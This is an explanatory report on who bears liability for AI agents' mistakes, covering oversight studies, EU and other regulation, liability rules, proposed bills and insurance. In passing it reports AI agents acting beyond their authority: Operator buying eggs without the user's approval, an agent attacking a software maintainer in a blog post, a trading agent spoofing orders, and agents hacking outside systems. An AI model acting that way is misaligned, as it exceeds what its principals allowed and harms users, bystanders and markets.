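The closest evidence on AI agents comes from coding. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, asked 1,053 paid testers to approve its commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

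At those rates, the $2 check in the booking example would no longer be worth its cost.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Loss prevented per $400 booking, at a 1% error rate | Smallest loss that justifies a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 70% | $2.80 | $286 |
| Coding testers, early in a session | 17% | $0.68 | $1,176 |
| Coding testers overall | 13.6% | $0.54 | $1,471 |
| Coding testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.20 | $4,000 |

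The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But real users approved 97% of individual requests, which is consistent with many of them clicking without reading. They rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code showed them. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but asking people fewer, more important questions seems to get more of their attention.

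Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They still supervised, but increasingly by watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That may be sensible for code that the user can restore, but it is much less useful for a payment that goes through in a second.

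Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by AI agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those figures are right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt people only about eight times per 1,000 actions. However, an AI model made these classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an AI agent that mainly makes payments.

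### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

A reviewer who makes an honest mistake may be more likely to be held liable if the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants saw its error rates.

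In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Participants who learned how often a scan that the AI called normal was abnormal were more sympathetic to the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

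Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result may matter too. In a second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had overruled an AI system that correctly detected a brain bleed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed healthcare publication, that a second reading takes longer but reduces legal risk.

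These were written cases, without expert witnesses or jury discussion. It is also unclear whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. The results matter less in England, where judges normally decide medical negligence claims without a jury. Even so, a radiologist who worries about juries has a reason to agree with the AI when she doubts it, which defeats much of the purpose of having her check.

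### Who takes the blame for a weak check?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

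One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude before they had to do it in an emergency. Public accounts still often focused on the pilots' mistakes.

A later crash partly supports her argument. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. However, investigators also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone,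 so she could probably have done more to prevent the crash.

The best reply to Elish is that civil courts can consider how much control a reviewer had. $2 pays for four minutes of checking by an employee who earns $30 an hour. If her employer expects 200 checks an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, and a court could find that the employer was careless and she was not. If she was careless, her employer is normally vicariously liable and pays the victim anyway. Adding a human reviewer can therefore give the victim a better claim in England, where nobody is vicariously liable for the AI agent itself.

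This reply works less well for criminal charges and professional discipline, which fall on the individual. It also does little for a consumer who reviews her own AI agent. If a traveller approves a ticket for the wrong day after 50 routine requests, her bank will say she authorised it, and she has no employer to cover the loss. Companies could shift losses to users by asking for approval more often. Courts should therefore consider whether the request gave her a realistic chance to notice the mistake, as well as whether she clicked "approve".

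### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or sets prices for life and health insurance, as well as many AI medical devices. An AI agent that books flights, trades for a private investor or drafts a lease usually falls outside this category.

Under article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, so a company could comply by monitoring an AI agent and stepping in when needed, if that is effective for the risk involved.

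These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates.

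The amendments also weakened a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. A company that assigns an untrained employee to check an AI agent could still be negligent.

The delay makes some claims harder because a patient or loan applicant cannot rely on a breach of article 14 until the new dates. She can still argue that a careful company would have provided similar oversight. After those dates, a breach could help a patient prove a defect under the EU's new product liability rules.

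### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. Booking a ticket for the wrong day would rarely have a significant enough effect to qualify.

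A company can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents or a law permits it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, so a clinic that wants an AI agent to decide on treatment will often need explicit consent.

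Adding a person who merely approves the result does not avoid article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made solely automated decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for financial loss.

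Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them contest the result, and let them ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

### Singapore's advice on when to ask a person

Singapore has published more detailed guidance specifically for AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for their AI agents.

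IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and final medical or legal decisions. It also recommends a check when an AI agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. They could use the $286 threshold from the booking example.

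IMDA also says that requests to reviewers should be short and make the risk clear, and that a reviewer may have to give written reasons for a high-risk decision. Where possible, companies should use fixed technical limits that an AI agent cannot bypass, like the automatic order limits that brokers must use. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the agency also suggests auditing how often reviewers override the AI.

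An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a reviewer who approves 97% of bookings may be doing a good job if 97% are correct. A better test is to add a few deliberate errors, as Anthropic did in its coding study, and count how many the reviewer catches. A company that did this would know whether its review was worth $2 and have good evidence if a customer later accused it of carelessness.

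### Can it be negligent not to use AI?

A professional may also be negligent for relying on human judgment when AI would have done better. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that, under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, the test is whether a competent colleague with similar seniority and expertise would have used AI for the task. One of the statement's examples is a radiologist who does not use an effective AI tool.

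For now, English doctors have a strong defence against claims that they were negligent not to use AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the *Bolam* test still applies, so a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. As long as many competent radiologists read scans without AI, a patient will struggle to show that her radiologist had to use it.

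American courts have sometimes required a new precaution before it became common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Hand, who also wrote this decision, held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to eye doctors who had not given a 32-year-old woman a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, even though other doctors did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and custom still carries more weight in medicine than in most other fields.

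Where the law requires a check, as it does for lawyers' court filings, using AI would not remove that duty. But where the law requires only reasonable care, the best check may itself be automated. In Anthropic's coding test, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers mostly approved. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still let through the other 11%.

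Suppose a similar automated check caught 89% of the booking service's errors and cost a few cents per booking. At the original 1% error rate, it would prevent $3.56 of loss per booking, so the service would be careless to leave it out. That would leave 11 errors in 10,000 bookings, and a $2 human check that caught 70% of them would prevent only 31 cents of loss per booking. The service would have a good argument that it did not need human review. It would first have to test the automated check on its own bookings, because a wrong date looks much more ordinary than a command to delete a database.

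## Which liability rule would work best, and can insurers carry the risk?

Strict liability for the deployer would probably work best where an error is easy to identify, such as a ticket booked for the wrong day. In trading and diagnosis, even a good decision can end badly, so a court needs a standard to judge the AI agent against. Neither strict liability nor such a standard helps a victim if the liable firm has no money, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from policies that might have covered the loss.

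### Care and activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the usual comparison of strict liability and negligence in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguished how carefully a firm acts from how much it does, which he called its activity level. Either rule can make a firm careful, but the two rules differ in who pays for accidents that reasonable care does not prevent.

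In the booking example, the $2 check prevents more loss than it costs, so the firm should pay for it under either rule. Even with the check, $1.20 of loss remains per booking, or $12,000 over 10,000 bookings. The 30 customers with wrong bookings bear that loss under negligence, while the firm bears it under strict liability.

Suppose the AI agent costs $3 per booking to run. With the check, the firm must charge at least $5 under negligence and $6.20 under strict liability. A customer who values the service at $5.50 would buy it for $5, even though the booking costs $6.20 once her expected loss is included. At $6.20 she would book the flight herself, which is the better result. Under strict liability, the firm might also stop offering the kinds of booking that go wrong most often.

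Shavell showed that this advantage disappears if customers know the risk, because they add the $1.20 to the price themselves. Few travellers know how often a booking service makes mistakes, so strict liability should still help them. Strict liability matters even more for strangers, such as the software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post, because they never agreed to a price.

Strict liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that a court would never hear about. If a 10-cent change to the AI agent's instructions halved the remaining errors, the firm would save 60 cents per booking in compensation. Under negligence, the firm would have a legal reason to make the change only if a customer's lawyer could discover it and prove that leaving it out was careless.

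### When the victim could also have taken care

A traveller can often cancel a wrong ticket for free within 24 hours. Suppose reading the confirmation takes 50 cents' worth of her time and would catch half of the remaining errors before the deadline. Reading it saves 60 cents on average, so she should read it. But if the firm always pays her back, she has little reason to do so.

The usual solution is to reduce an injured person's compensation if she was careless. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the rules for negligence cases vary widely among American states. Suppose a patient ignores a chatbot's warning and is half to blame for a $100,000 injury. She recovers $50,000 in 35 states. In ten others she recovers nothing, because they bar anyone who is at least 50% at fault. Four states and the District of Columbia bar a claimant who is even 1% at fault.

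Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, worries that developers will routinely argue that the user was at least half to blame. This is a real danger with AI agents, because users approve so many of the agents' requests without reading them.

### When the firm cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) considers firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $500,000 runs an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $4 million in losses. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its own expected cost is $5,000. It would save money by not buying a $10,000 safeguard that removed the danger.

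A stricter liability rule does not fix this, because the start-up already stands to lose everything. A legislature could instead require it to hold more capital or buy insurance, or make a richer company, such as the developer, share the liability.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

Strict liability for deployers would treat software more like employees, whose careless mistakes firms already have to pay for. The deployer also chooses the task, sets the spending limits and can include expected losses in its price.

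Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability would discourage firms from using AI agents if those firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This is a serious problem for small deployers, which often cannot recover much from a developer whose contract caps its liability. Strict liability also needs a definition of error. A ticket for 3 April is wrong if the customer asked for 4 March, but a share that falls in price was not necessarily a bad purchase. Without a standard for good advice, strict liability would make every investment service cover its customers' losses.

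The case for making developers pay is that they can often prevent the harm most cheaply. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler without his authorisation. OpenAI had built a safeguard that was supposed to make Operator ask first. Fowler had no way to fix that safeguard, but OpenAI could fix it for every user at once.

But a developer cannot control everything deployers do with its model. If a clinic removes a safety check and the developer pays for the resulting injuries, the clinic has less reason to be careful. Haykel suggests a compromise in which the developer is presumed liable if the victim shows that the AI agent departed from published reliability methods or good industry practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had reasonable safeguards. This would help victims who cannot inspect the software,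 although the industry would first need to agree on what good practice is.

### Standards for software without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a different test in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, and an AI agent may have no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would therefore have courts apply objective standards. Courts would either presume that the software intended the foreseeable results of its actions or ask whether the people behind it took reasonable care. They argue that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care a company owes.

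This would close the gap in the wheat-trading example, where an AI agent learned on its own to mislead the market by placing orders and then cancelling them. A regulator could treat the false orders as deliberate and make the firm give up its profits. Sending the user to prison for an intention that nobody had would be much harsher, so the approach suits civil claims better than criminal ones. Courts would also have to decide whether "reasonable" means as good as a competent human or as good as other available software.

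Yao's more specific "reasonable agent" standard would require developers to build in constraint verification, epistemic transparency, runtime grounding and forensic logging. When making a booking, the AI agent might check the user's $600 limit before paying, point out that the date "3/4" is ambiguous, ask the user before departing from the plan, and keep a reliable record.

Developers could build to that list and courts could check compliance with it, which is a big advantage over a general duty to be reasonable. However, it is still a fault standard, so the customers would bear the $12,000 if the AI agent met all four requirements. If the agent asked for confirmation too often, users would probably start approving everything.

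### Safe harbours for audited firms

A safe harbour gives a company some protection from lawsuits if it meets set conditions. Haykel describes a California bill from 2025, SB 813, that would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to audit AI developers. A developer that passed would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This is attractive because auditors could find dangerous faults before anyone was hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

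Auditors that compete for developers' business may attract them by being lenient, though, and an audit can become outdated as soon as the developer changes its model. OpenAI had also cleared Operator for limited release before the agent bought the eggs. Immunity may be an unnecessary reward anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has already told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

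The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from claims over their AI's errors when licensed professionals use it, if the developers publish details of its limits and failures. The doctor or lawyer using the AI would be responsible instead. That is defensible when the professional reviews the output, but it makes little sense when an AI agent acts before the professional has seen it.

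A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer only from lawsuits by its own customers, who accepted its terms, and leave injured strangers free to sue. It could also cap damages instead of removing them.

### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. America's vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. For small losses, a fund could be much cheaper than litigation, since few people will hire a lawyer over a $400 booking. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one covering unauthorised transactions by financial AI agents.

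A fund can also reward firms that take less care. Suppose two booking services are the same size. One spends $2 per booking on review and still causes $1.20 of loss per booking, while the other skips review and causes $4. If both pay the same levy, it must be $2.60 per booking to cover their combined losses.

| Rule | Total cost per booking to the firm with review | Total cost per booking to the firm without review |
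|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| Fund with an equal levy | $4.60 | $2.60 |

Under the fund, the careless firm has lower costs than the careful one, so the careful firm will leave if membership is voluntary. The fund could instead charge each firm according to its record, or pay victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as America's oil spill fund does.

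### Giving an AI agent its own money

Some proposals would make the AI agent a legal person with assets. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not propose it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

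The best argument for making AI agents legal persons is that companies are artificial persons too. If each agent held a $1 million fund, a victim could claim from it without working out which of several companies caused the error. But an owner could put only $1,000 into an agent and owe nothing more if it caused a $50,000 loss. The law could prevent that by requiring an adequate fund, but it could achieve the same result by requiring the owner to buy insurance.

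*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents without assets use their reputation as collateral, so that a default would lower their public score. That might deter an AI agent that needs future business, but it would not compensate the victim. A developer could also start again with a new AI agent that has a clean record.

Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents will in practice obey or break the law whether or not they are legal persons. A simpler response is to register each agent to a responsible human or company, as Blycha and colleagues propose. The software maintainer would then have known whom to sue.

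### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration mostly wants to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports making developers financially responsible but thinks existing laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may not be strong enough. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is one test of those laws. It alleges that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

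The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent (*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, National Law Review, 2025). The solvency condition is sensible because it keeps the deployer in the case when the developer cannot pay.

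More proposals followed in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Another Senate draft combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

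Several AI agents hacked other organisations' systems in 2026, which drew attention to the harm agents can do to outsiders. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for such hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reported on 7 October (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

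The SAFE AI Act would go further and hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the current bills on advanced AI, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

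| Proposal | Who could be liable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Introduced in 2025, not law |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators, for hacking | Introduced, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, to third parties | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers, to third parties | Discussion draft |

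The focus on third parties is reasonable because strangers cannot protect themselves by contract. A traveller whose AI agent buys the wrong ticket is a user rather than a third party, so she would probably still depend on her contracts and on payment law.

### Which policies cover an AI agent's mistake?

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of loss, and most older policies do not mention AI. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an AI agent's error even if it did not consider that risk when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

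| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI agent's error that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some claims such as libel | It switches off a customer's freezer and the food spoils |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from professional mistakes | It leaves the renewal option out of a lease |
| Medical malpractice | Injuries from negligent care | It renews a blood thinner without asking about painkillers |
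| Cyber | Hacking and data breaches | A hacker uses it to steal customers' data |
| Crime | Theft and some fraudulent transfers | A fraudster uses it to divert a company's payment |

General liability insurance would not normally cover a wrong booking, because the customer has lost only money. The booking service would need professional liability insurance, and even that would rarely pay, because a $400 claim is far below a typical deductible. Roughly 30 errors in every 10,000 bookings are predictable, so the service can treat the resulting $12,000 as an ordinary cost. It needs insurance for the rare software update that makes the agent misread every date and costs customers $4 million.

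### The new AI exclusions

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The first removes cover for injury, property damage, libel and similar claims arising from generative AI. The second removes cover only for libel and similar claims, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work. An insurer can choose one or none.

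The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An AI agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet that definition. A policyholder could still argue that the damage arose from an action, such as switching off a freezer, and not from content. That argument is fairly weak, because the agent generated the command that switched it off.

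Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional liability and directors' insurance that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If a law firm's policy had that exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for the missing renewal option even if a lawyer's failure to check was the main cause. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet.

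Regulators can protect victims by limiting these exclusions. English solicitors must carry insurance that meets minimum terms. Those terms allow only a fixed list of exclusions, and AI is not on it, so a client of an English firm should have cover when an AI agent drafts a bad lease. Clients in most American states have no such guarantee.

### What dedicated AI insurance pays for

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, mainly by guaranteeing that a system will perform to an agreed level. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that covers legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla later advertised limits of up to $25 million.

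According to the *Financial Times*, Armilla's policy might pay for underperformance, such as a chatbot's accuracy falling from 95% to 85%, but not for an error alone. A booking service with an expected error rate of 1% would therefore have no cover for its usual mistakes, but could have cover if an update raised the rate to 10%. This suits the service quite well, since it can budget for its usual mistakes, but it suits a clinic much less well, because a single expected error could leave a patient with $2 million of care costs.

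Other policies have low limits for particular losses. QBE, for example, offered to insure fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's total limit. A buyer should therefore check the limit for each kind of loss as well as the total.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to an audit against its own standard for AI agents. One advantage over a safe harbour is that whoever carries the insurance risk loses money if the audit is too lenient. But the start-up benefits from persuading companies that they need both the audit and the insurance, so its claims about how well the standard works deserve some caution.

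### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, so it must charge each firm at least $10,000 a year. If the claims are independent, the annual total would exceed $20 million less than once every 500 years on average.

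Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that one fault hits them all. The insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If keeping $1 billion available costs 5% a year, each firm's premium rises by $50,000, from $10,000 to $60,000.

Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes, because firms use different models and give them different permissions. Insurers do not yet know where, and developers replace models faster than claims data accumulates. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that produced 10,000 losses at once. Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, so the cover is unavailable when many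 victims need it.

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear plants to carry private insurance, and operators now also contribute to a shared pool if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. Developers of widely used AI models could contribute to a similar pool for faults that affect many deployers at once, while each deployer buys ordinary insurance for its own mistakes. Insurers would need much better data to price either kind of coverage, so requiring reports of serious AI incidents would be a useful first step.
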